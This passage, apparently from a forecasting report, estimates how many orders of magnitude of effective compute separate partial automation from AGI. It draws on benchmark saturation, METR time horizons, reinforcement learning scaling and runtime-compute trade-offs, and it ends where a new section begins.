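Some of the hardest benchmarks have gone from almost unsolved to almost solved in little more than a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The later FrontierMath score is for a corrected set of problems.

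Both changes took about 14 months. The table converts that time into OOMs of effective compute, then uses the logistic curve to estimate the width of each benchmark from 10 to 90 percent. The conversion is rough arithmetic, not a published measurement. It uses the 1.4 OOMs a year from above, with 1.0 and 2.4 from the opening section as low and high cases.

| Growth in effective compute | OOMs in 14 months | Width of ARC-AGI-2 | Width of FrontierMath Tier 4 |
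|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 OOM a year | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 OOMs a year | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.4 OOMs a year | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Widths of 1 to 2 OOMs are much smaller than the 5 to 22 OOMs that the 2022 papers suggest for BIG-Bench and MMLU. At the rates in those papers, 1.6 OOMs would have added about 8 to 33 points to a score, but these two scores rose by about 90 points each.

The growth rate alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that each of these benchmarks contains problems of similar difficulty, whereas BIG-Bench and MMLU mix easy and hard questions. A model that can solve one Tier 4 problem may be close to solving most of the others. If so, the steep rise is weak evidence of how much tasks vary in difficulty across the economy.

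There are also reasons to doubt that growth in effective compute produced the whole rise:

- Developers can train on problems that resemble a benchmark. This can raise the score quickly without making the model much better at other work. Ho and colleagues left out systems built for a particular benchmark because their results would misrepresent the models' general capability.
- The first and last FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Errors in the original problems would have limited how high any model could score, so correcting them could make later progress look faster. They matter less for the first score, since a model at 5 percent was failing nearly everything anyway.
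- Scores depend on the prompt, on the software that connects a model to its tools, and on how much compute it uses while answering. If any of these changed between the two dates, the rise reflects more than training.

These benchmarks also attract attention because their scores rose so fast, so choosing them in hindsight makes the typical benchmark look narrower than it is.

### From the easiest benchmark to the hardest

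The recent scores are more useful for estimating spacing because they let us place Tier 4, a very hard benchmark, on Ho and colleagues' scale. In July 2025 the strongest models had a capability of about 2.5 and solved only about 5 percent of Tier 4, so its difficulty must be above 2.5. If capability kept rising by 0.55 units a year, it had reached about 3.2 by September 2026. Models had solved nearly all of Tier 4 by then, so its difficulty must be below 3.2.

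WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0, so the distance between the two benchmarks is 2.5 to 3.2 units. At 0.39 units per OOM, that comes to about 6.5 to 8.3 OOMs of effective compute.

This range is too wide because WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so a model that guesses scores 50 percent, and a difficulty of 0 corresponds to guessing. Halfway between guessing and a perfect score is 75 percent, which requires a capability of 1.1. Measuring from there shrinks the distance to 1.4 to 2.1 units, or 3.6 to 5.4 OOMs. Using the lowest and highest Llama results for capability gained per OOM widens the range to 3 to 8 OOMs.

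The central range agrees with Davidson's 4 to 5 OOMs, although it is based on different benchmarks and five more years of models. The agreement is partly luck. WinoGrande may not be the easiest of the 38 benchmarks, and starting from an easier one would widen the range. Starting from the point where models had mastered a fifth of the benchmarks would narrow it. The calculation also assumes that extra compute and better algorithms raise capability on both tests in the same way, which is doubtful because one tests pronouns and the other tests research-level mathematics.

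A larger problem is that benchmark makers kept writing harder tests as models improved, so the spread of difficulties partly reflects how long they have been doing so. If they had stopped in 2020, the hardest test would have been much easier and the spread narrower. The difficulty of paid work doesn't depend on when researchers stop writing tests, but few of its problems are as hard as those in Tier 4. Tests built from real jobs are a better guide to how difficulty varies across paid work.

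## Whether longer tasks need proportionally more training compute

A person can answer a multiple-choice benchmark question in a minute, but an audit takes weeks and a drug development programme takes years. If training compute must rise in proportion to task length, the gap between 20 percent and full automation could be very wide.

### Horizon length

This argument rests on horizon length, a concept from Cotra's biological anchors report. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives her definition as how much data a model must process, on average, before we can tell whether a change to it improved or worsened its performance. A model learning to predict the next word can be corrected after every word, so its horizon is very short. If a model is learning to run a company, it might take a year to find out whether a change helped.

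In its simplest form, the cost of training is

training compute = compute per second of thinking × seconds per example × number of examples

If the model size and the number of examples stay the same, examples that last 1,000 times as long take 1,000 times as much training compute. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so if a 1-second horizon were enough to automate some paid tasks and AGI needed a 1-year horizon, the gap would be about 7.5 OOMs. It would be wider if AGI also needed a larger model.

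Davidson thought the contrast between 1 second and a year was too extreme. He expected the weaker AI to need a horizon longer than 1 second, and developers to find a way to train AGI with one shorter than a year. Going from 10 seconds to a month multiplies the horizon by about 260,000, or 5.4 OOMs, which he rounded to 5. His "extremely tentative" conclusion was that the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

He gave the argument a weight of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, the same as the animal comparisons. He did so because researchers dispute whether horizon length is a useful concept, and because he didn't know whether AI at the 20 percent mark would have a very different horizon from AGI.

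He gave this argument more weight if AGI needs a lot of compute. An AGI that took only 1e30 2020-FLOP to train would be about 5.5 OOMs beyond the largest run he knew of, which leaves little room for a 5-OOM difference in training compute between short and long horizons. If AGI takes 1e38 or more, long horizons become a likely explanation for the high requirement, while short-horizon training could still produce AI that does a lot of paid work. In that case, his best guess for the gap rose to 5 or 6 OOMs.

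There is good reason to doubt that training compute must rise with task length. People can learn to manage year-long projects without completing thousands of them, because they learn shorter skills, get feedback along the way, and combine what they know. Developers can also reward a model for intermediate steps, and the model may apply what it learned from short examples to longer work. Most of GPT-4's training compute went to predicting one word at a time, yet it could complete some tasks that take people several minutes.

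### METR's time horizons

We can test the argument with METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can do, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant skills on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people took. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

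Time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, whereas horizon length describes how much a model must process in training before useful feedback arrives. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours.

In a table METR (2026) published in January, the first version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's results, lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

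Task length rose 206-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours. If compute rose in proportion to task length, that step would have taken 2.3 OOMs of effective compute. The two models came out about 2.9 years apart, so effective compute grew by 2.9 OOMs even at 1 OOM a year, the low end of recent estimates, and by 4.9 OOMs at Ho's best guess for software progress. By this measure, longer tasks need more than a proportional increase in compute.

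This doesn't confirm the horizon-length argument, because longer tasks also tend to be harder. They involve more decisions, and an early mistake can ruin the later work. Developers might need a more capable model for such tasks even if none of its training examples were long.

### Doublings per order of magnitude

We can extend the trend by counting how many times the time horizon doubled for each order of magnitude of effective compute. METR doesn't publish this figure, so the arithmetic here is rough. A 206-fold increase in the time horizon is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.5 months.

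The target task lengths are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) of a person's time. Working hours are the right unit because a 24-hour task takes an employee three working days, as a commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* points out. Starting from 12-hour tasks, it takes 3.8 doublings of task length to reach a month and 7.4 to reach a year.

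| Growth of effective compute per year | Growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | Doublings per OOM | From 12 hours to a month | From 12 hours to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 OOM | 2.9 OOMs | 2.6 | 1.4 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |
| 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2.4 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

The estimated distances in OOMs are proportional to the assumed growth rate, so uncertainty about software progress changes the distance to month-long or year-long tasks by more than a factor of two. It doesn't change the time needed, as long as the same rate is used to convert OOMs back into years. If the trend continues, every row implies about 17 months to reach month-long tasks and 2.8 years to reach year-long ones. Combining the distance from the bottom row with the growth rate from the top row would make the estimated time much too long.

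The two time horizons aren't strictly comparable, because METR corrected an error in its method on 3 March 2026, after it had published the GPT-4 figure. Using Opus 4.6's pre-correction horizon of about 14.5 hours adds only 0.3 of a doubling. The uncertainty about GPT-4 matters more, since METR's interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes gives a range of 6.7 to 8.8 doublings.

### Measuring compute directly

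The calculation above depends on a guess about how much algorithms improved. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) avoid this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by comparing models of different sizes within one family, where the algorithms are nearly the same. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which together span about 4 OOMs of training compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

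On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.454. This means that

time horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.454

Ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, which is 1.5 doublings per OOM. Tasks ten times as long therefore need 2.2 OOMs more compute, whereas exact proportion would require 1 OOM. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, reaching a month of work takes 2.5 OOMs and reaching a year takes 4.9, close to the figures in the 1.7 row of the table.

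We can also run the calculation backwards to estimate algorithmic progress. If each OOM gives 1.5 doublings, the 7.7 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 took 5.1 OOMs, or about 1.8 a year. Subtracting 0.7 for growth in physical compute leaves 1.1 for algorithms, a factor of about 11 a year, which is close to Ho's best guess of 10. Whitfill and colleagues estimate only 3.5 times a year, partly because they used the slower trend from 2019 to 2025, and their interval runs from about 2 to 37.

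The post about tenfold compute takes a simpler approach, plotting METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates for many models. Ten times the physical compute corresponds to a time horizon about 5 times as long, or 3.2 times as long with only the four GPT models. These slopes are steeper than Whitfill and colleagues' slope, as we would expect, because newer models also had better algorithms. One commenter asked an AI model to guess the effective compute of OpenAI's models and estimated that month-long tasks were 3.5 OOMs beyond o3, a 2025 model with a time horizon of one and a half to two hours. That is roughly 1.8 doublings per OOM, though the commenter warned that the exercise "doesn't really make sense".

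### Is the slope constant?

All these projections assume that each doubling requires the same amount of compute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that this was wrong for short tasks, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

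GPT-4 started inside this easy stretch, so the average from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 understates the compute needed for later doublings. About 3.1 of the 7.7 doublings happened below 30 minutes. In the extreme case where those needed no extra compute, each later doubling took 1.7 times as many OOMs as the table assumes. The 1.7 row would then give 4.1 OOMs for a month and 7.9 for a year.

Recent progress suggests otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings in one year, all above the range where doublings are easy. If effective compute grows by 1.7 OOMs a year and the time horizon keeps doubling at this pace, month-long tasks would need only 1.8 OOMs more than Opus 4.6, and year-long tasks 3.5 OOMs more.

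Either each doubling came to need less effective compute, or effective compute grew faster than 1.7 OOMs that year. Some evidence supports faster growth, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated the company's research in 2026 and reported that its models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. That leaves better algorithms and data, which would mean effective compute grew faster. If that explains the recent doublings, each one may have needed as much effective compute as before.

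Whitfill and colleagues found weak evidence that returns to compute diminish. A curve that flattens at higher compute fits their data slightly better than a straight line. If the curve does flatten, the last stretch to AGI would take more compute than the table shows. Some of the flattening may come from Meta training all the Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger ones. The points lay closer to a straight line after the researchers corrected for this.

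It is also possible that each doubling of task length requires a smaller proportional increase in training compute than the last. Someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, and the extra skill needed may be small. Suppose the first doubling after 12 hours takes 0.66 OOM, as the slope of 0.454 implies, and each later one takes 10 percent fewer OOMs than the one before. Month-long tasks would then be 2.2 OOMs away and year-long tasks 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take 6.6 OOMs in total, so a model trained with that much more compute could do tasks of any length.

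The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also relates time horizon to effective compute in its December 2025 model. It has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Such forecasts depend heavily on whether later doublings of the time horizon take more or less compute than earlier ones, which isn't yet clear from the data.

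### From time horizon to the gap

The distance from 12 hours to a year isn't the effective FLOP gap, because nobody knows which time horizons correspond to 20 percent and 100 percent of cognitive tasks. With the slope from Whitfill and colleagues, the relation is

gap in OOMs = 2.2 × log10(time horizon of AGI / time horizon at 20 percent)

If AI reaches the 20 percent mark when it can do tasks that take a person a working day (8 hours), and AGI must be able to do tasks that take a working year, the gap is 5.3 OOMs. If the 20 percent mark requires week-long tasks (40 working hours) and AGI only month-long ones, the gap is 1.4 OOMs. Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs corresponds to a 65-fold difference in task length, such as from one day to three months. AGI may not need to do a whole year's work in one piece, since several AIs could divide a project as employees do.

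As a rough check, we can use the same slope to place Opus 4.6 on Davidson's scale. GPT-2 took 4e21 FLOP and had a time horizon of 2 seconds. Twelve hours is about 22,000 times as long, which requires 9.5 OOMs more compute. This puts Opus 4.6 at about 1e31 2020-FLOP. Davidson's AGI requirement of 1e36 is 4.9 OOMs higher, which corresponds to a time horizon of about one working year. The match is partly luck, since Fithian's result shows that the slope isn't constant over this range.

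### How far to trust the time horizons

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its mid-2026 task suite. Mythos Preview's figure is therefore little more than a lower bound, and it is only 0.4 of a doubling above 12 hours, which is too small a difference to show whether the trend is changing. The suite had few long tasks, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take 8 hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

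ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not change the number of doublings per OOM, but it could put a one-month time horizon anywhere from 2.6 to 5.0 doublings away, instead of 3.8.

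The 50 percent threshold also overstates AI's practical ability, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR put the 80 percent time horizon of Opus 4.6 at roughly one hour in February 2026. Reaching a month from there would take 7.4 doublings, and reaching a year would take 11. At 1.5 doublings per OOM, that is 4.9 and 7.3 OOMs, compared with 2.5 and 4.9 at the 50 percent threshold. Davidson's definition of the gap doesn't specify a success rate, but AI will usually need to succeed more than 50 percent of the time to take over a task profitably.

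METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude. METR's human times also come from people who started each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so an experienced employee would be faster. If the employee needs a quarter of the time, a 12-hour time horizon represents 3 hours of the employee's work, and the distance to a month of such work grows by two doublings, or 1.3 OOMs of effective compute.

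Real work is also less well defined than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a program that checks the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (late 2026), Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's data on its own use of AI with forecasts based on METR's chart. He found that the company's real-world 80 percent time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

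*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 revision of its tests. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

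These weaknesses fit the horizon-length argument better than the software results do. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Slow feedback may therefore make some tasks require much more compute to learn, even if length alone does not.

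## Counting compute when models learn by trial and think longer

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind good scores more likely. Since about September 2024, AI developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model can now become more capable through more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, without a larger pre-training run. This makes it harder to say how much effective compute a given ability requires.

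### A better model from a smaller run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, would have needed around 1e27 FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the old trend of a hundredfold increase per generation, according to the publication Transformer. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than GPT-4.5, though the figures for both models are uncertain. Yet GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

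According to Epoch, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques matches the performance that used to take $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch suspects that it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments.

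In Davidson's accounting, if physical compute falls tenfold and performance stays the same, the software multiplier has risen by 1 OOM. But Epoch warns that the saving depends on the benchmark. If reasoning techniques add 1 OOM of effective compute in coding and almost none in some other kind of work, GPT-5 has no single amount of effective compute.

GPT-5 was part of a broader pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total, while most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The difference is about 1.3 OOMs. Estimates that apply the growth of the largest runs to the best models, as some of the time-horizon conversions do, may therefore count compute that those models never used. If the same gains took less compute, the estimate of the compute still needed is also lower.

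These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A $500 million run, roughly what Epoch thinks Grok 4 cost, would be a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If experiments grow in proportion to final runs, leaving them out doesn't change the gap, because the gap is a ratio. But if learning by trial needs more experiments for each final run, counting only final runs understates the compute behind the progress and makes the gap look too narrow.

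### AlphaStar and GPT-1

The evidence available in 2023 suggested that reinforcement learning would widen the gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The two were similar in size, at 117 million parameters for GPT-1 and 139 million for AlphaStar. But GPT-1 took about 1e19 FLOP to train, while AlphaStar took about 2e23, which is 20,000 times as much. That is a difference of 4.3 OOMs, which Davidson rounds to 4.

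He gave three reasons for the difference. AlphaStar probably had a longer horizon, its training data were noisier, and it learned by playing against a league of other programs. He believed that reinforcement learning systems generally use several orders of magnitude more compute than language models of the same size, but he had read AlphaStar's compute off a chart and hadn't checked the wider pattern.

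If language models of a certain size can automate some paid tasks, but others need a reinforcement learning system of similar size, Davidson would expect a gap of more than 4 OOMs. He thought this could combine with other factors that widen the gap. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calculates that if the compute needed for reinforcement learning tasks varies by 4 OOMs, as it seems to for language tasks, and these tasks also need an extra 4 OOMs, then the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement learning task are more than 8 OOMs apart. This affects the gap only if people are paid to do tasks at both extremes.

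Long horizons explain part of the compute used to train AlphaStar, and Davidson already lists horizon length as a separate reason for a wide gap. Widening the gap by the full amount for both learning by trial and long horizons therefore counts some of the width twice.

A bigger problem is that models of the same size can have very different abilities. AlphaStar beat nearly all human players, while GPT-1 could do almost no useful work, so some of AlphaStar's extra compute went into greater ability. We could instead compare AlphaStar with GPT-3, which took about the same compute (3e23 FLOP) and could write coherent but mediocre paragraphs on almost any subject, while AlphaStar was expert at only one game. This suggests that learning by trial takes more compute, but we can't infer from it how many OOMs more it takes for paid work.

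### What more practice buys

Reasoning models have already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so they need far less reinforcement learning than AlphaStar's example implies. In November 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, pointed to an xAI chart showing that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pre-training. That doubles the total, which adds only 0.3 OOM. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity.

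Ord doubts that reinforcement learning will keep needing so little compute. He draws on OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Giving a model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. But 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent, half the slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart covering OpenAI's o1 and o3 models is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

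To compare this with pre-training, Ord estimates how much runtime compute can substitute for training compute, using Jones's work on Hex and Epoch AI's report *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). By his reading, 100 times more training compute has about the same effect as 1,000 times more runtime compute.

| Where the extra compute goes | To raise a score from 20 to 80 percent | To match one GPT generation |
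|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | about 20× | 100× |
| Thinking at runtime | 100× | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

The 20× figure follows from Ord's exchange rate, though he doesn't give it himself. By these figures, reinforcement learning needs three times as many OOMs of compute as pre-training for the same gain. If it had to supply both of Davidson's GPT-sized jumps alone, the gap would be about 12 OOMs instead of 4 or 5. No developer would choose that route while pre-training still worked, so the 12-OOM estimate applies only to abilities that models can't get from text.

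The million-fold estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate between training and runtime compute. Davidson reads Jones's Hex results as showing that 10 times more training cuts runtime compute by a factor of 15, so 100 times more training cuts it by a factor of 225. Doubling the OOMs in 225, as Ord does, gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, or 4.7 OOMs instead of 6. Ord's slopes also come mainly from one exam and one company, because other developers keep their training curves confidential.

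Epoch found that, early on, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, whereas Ord's rates make it worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. The two findings can probably be reconciled. Ord found that reinforcement learning modestly improves a model at a fixed answer length but also lets it make good use of answers around 30 times longer, and that most of the improvement came from the extra length. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one therefore credits training with gains that also require more compute at runtime.

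They agree that reinforcement learning could not keep scaling quickly without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it goes from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. Those increases add little to total training compute, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute, or 0.7 OOM a year, which at Ord's rates is equivalent to about 0.2 OOM of pre-training.

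Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the gains that needed little compute ran out. Time horizons kept lengthening after he wrote, but better algorithms and longer thinking also lengthen them, so the trend doesn't show whether he was right about reinforcement learning. The curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* suggest that some methods may also reach a performance limit.

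### Thinking longer in place of training more

Runtime compute can substitute for training compute in several ways. A model can reason step by step, search through possible continuations as AlphaGo Zero did, or produce many answers and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

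If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a programming problem on each independent try, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95 percent chance in 3,000. An automatic test then picks out the working program. Marketing strategies have no such test, so extra attempts help much less there.

Villalobos and Atkinson studied several of these techniques and estimated how much training compute they could save without losing performance.

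| Kind of task | Extra runtime compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or skills | 1 to 2 OOMs | about 1 OOM |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | 2 to 3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and attempts that are cheap to repeat | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

They had seen the largest savings only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. A later comparison supports the smallest savings. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models need about 111,000 thinking tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute need 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or 1.2 OOMs (MIRI gives 1.4).

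The trade has limits. Villalobos and Atkinson think that combining techniques can usually save up to 2 or 3 OOMs, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also says the trade works only over a limited range, often a few OOMs. Davidson had found a conflict between experiments, which supported a few OOMs, and a theoretical argument, which seemed to let the trade continue more or less indefinitely. The reviewer disagreed and sent him a theoretical model in which the trade stops at about 3 OOMs. Davidson's simulations left the trade out by default, but the reviewer wanted it included because the results are very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it.

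### Reaching a task early at a high price

If longer thinking reduces the training compute needed for every task by the same factor, the gap in OOMs doesn't change. A reduction of 2 OOMs moves Davidson's best-guess thresholds for 20 percent and full automation from 1e32 and 1e36 2020-FLOP to 1e30 and 1e34, which are still 4 OOMs apart.

But the savings differ between tasks. Suppose the first 20 percent of tasks include a lot of coding and other work that is easy to check, and save 3 OOMs, while the hardest tasks save only 1. The two thresholds become 1e29 and 1e35, and the gap widens to 6 OOMs. If the savings were reversed, for example because the hardest tasks were mathematical proofs, the gap would narrow to 2. Widening seems more likely, since the upper threshold depends on whichever hard task saves the least. Reinforcement learning also tends to widen the gap, because it too works best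 when a program can score the answer.

Cost works against this. Although Davidson leaves running costs out of his definition, he concedes in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. In that case, he thinks it is more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable. We can get a rough idea of the effect from his figure of $10 an hour for a brain's worth of computation:

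- To replace someone paid $40 an hour, a developer can raise runtime compute at most fourfold, or 0.6 OOM.
- To replace a specialist paid $400 an hour, the limit is 40-fold, or 1.6 OOMs.

In Villalobos and Atkinson's example of the coding model AlphaCode, using 1.5 OOMs more runtime compute saves 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls by 0.4 OOM for the cheaper worker's tasks and by 1.1 OOMs for the specialist's. If the hardest tasks are also the best paid, the profit condition narrows the gap by about 0.7 OOM. Both estimates are rough, but they show that the width of the gap depends on how much an employer will pay for each answer.

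Longer, more expensive thinking can also help AI developers before it raises the share of tasks that AI can readily perform. Villalobos and Atkinson expect companies to offer the public cheap versions of their models and keep the costly ones for a few customers or for internal uses such as AI research. A developer might therefore speed up its own research with a model that would lose money as a customer service agent, and cross the rest of the gap sooner.

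### Does chain of thought fit a multiplier?

In the written review, the reviewer argues that Davidson's unit can't represent some kinds of progress. Researchers calculate a software multiplier by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need for the same result. The reviewer's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets the model to reason in steps before answering. The reviewer considers this a qualitative advance, like going from snap judgement to deliberate thought, which such comparisons can't capture. The reviewer thought a few more tricks like it might bring AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years.

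The software multiplier can depend on the performance level at which it is measured. Davidson describes a comparison between two chess engines, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. Stockfish needs 2 to 3 OOMs less compute than Fritz to play at Fritz's level, but Fritz would need more than 10 extra OOMs to play at Stockfish's level. Either number could serve as the software multiplier, and if the old method can't reach the new level at any scale, there is no multiplier at that level.

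Advances of this kind widen the gap as measured in 2020-FLOP, because tasks that need long reasoning would take 2020 methods enormous amounts of compute, if those methods could do them at all. But the same advances let developers cross the gap very quickly, so takeoff is shorter. Chain-of-thought prompting may not count as progress beyond 2020 methods, because researchers introduced it in 2022, within the time that Davidson allows his 2020 experts for experiments.

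Reasoning models are a fair test of the objection because they came after the review and are built on the same idea. Epoch estimates that the new techniques are equivalent to using about 10 times as much pre-training compute. That is 1 OOM, or a quarter of Davidson's central gap, which is a lot for a single change but far from the whole gap. But the estimate is an average over benchmarks that models with and without the techniques can both attempt, so it would miss the tasks where the change mattered most. The reviewer also thought that without such techniques, takeoff could be slower than Davidson's model predicts, because Davidson may have underestimated the gap.

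### A multiplier or an exponent

The reviewer also disputes Davidson's choice to multiply software progress by physical compute, even if we can measure software progress. The reviewer thinks better software may instead raise the exponent on compute, so that its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

The main evidence is Droppo and Elibol's 2021 comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. For both architectures, the error falls towards the same floor as training compute C rises:

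error = floor + A × (C / C₀)^(−b)

The exponent b is 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, and the two curves cross at C₀ = 3.5e18 FLOP. Setting the errors equal gives

C_LSTM / C₀ = (C_Transformer / C₀)^1.18

where 1.18 is 0.197 / 0.167. At 100 times C₀, a Transformer matches an LSTM that has 2.3 times as much compute. At a million times C₀, it matches one with 12 times as much.

The reviewer calculates that an advance of this kind, measured at 1e24 FLOP, would be worth about 150 times more at 1e36, because (1e12)^0.18 is about 150. Three such advances would make Davidson's software estimate too low by a factor of several million. If the exponents compound, the factor is (1e12)^0.64, or about 50 million, since 1.18³ is about 1.64.

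We divide the width of the gap by the exponent. A gap of 4 OOMs in 2020-FLOP becomes 4 / 1.18 = 3.4 OOMs of physical compute after one such advance and 2.4 after three. Three advances would shrink Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs to 0.6 to 4.9. This objection therefore suggests a narrower gap in actual chips and a faster crossing.

Other data give it some support. Stockfish can match Fritz with about 100 times less compute when Fritz runs on little compute, and with about 500 times less when Fritz has 100 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5. However, Stockfish's lead in Elo points falls from about 1,000 to 800 over the same range, and Davidson calls the result ambiguous. Chess engines also use this compute at runtime, not in training. Ho's more recent figures for Transformers and LSTMs imply an exponent of at least 1.4, but they come from very small models.

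All of these exponents have to be extrapolated a long way. Droppo and Elibol's must be extrapolated from a crossing point more than 17 OOMs below Davidson's AGI requirement. The reviewer guesses that an advance as large as the Transformer might come every 5 to 10 years. That would mean one or two between 2020 and the early 2030s, which would reduce a 4-OOM gap by 0.6 to 1.1 OOMs.

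## Whether a tail of hard tasks widens the gap

Better software may make each OOM easier to cross, but the number of OOMs still depends on how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easy ones. Tasks differ because AI has comparative advantages, meaning that some tasks are much easier for AI than others, relative to how hard people find them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives an extreme example. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Seeing feels effortless, yet it occupies a large part of the brain and takes a machine a great deal of computation.

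A tail of very hard tasks could add several OOMs to the gap while accounting for very little paid work.

### Why some tasks need more compute

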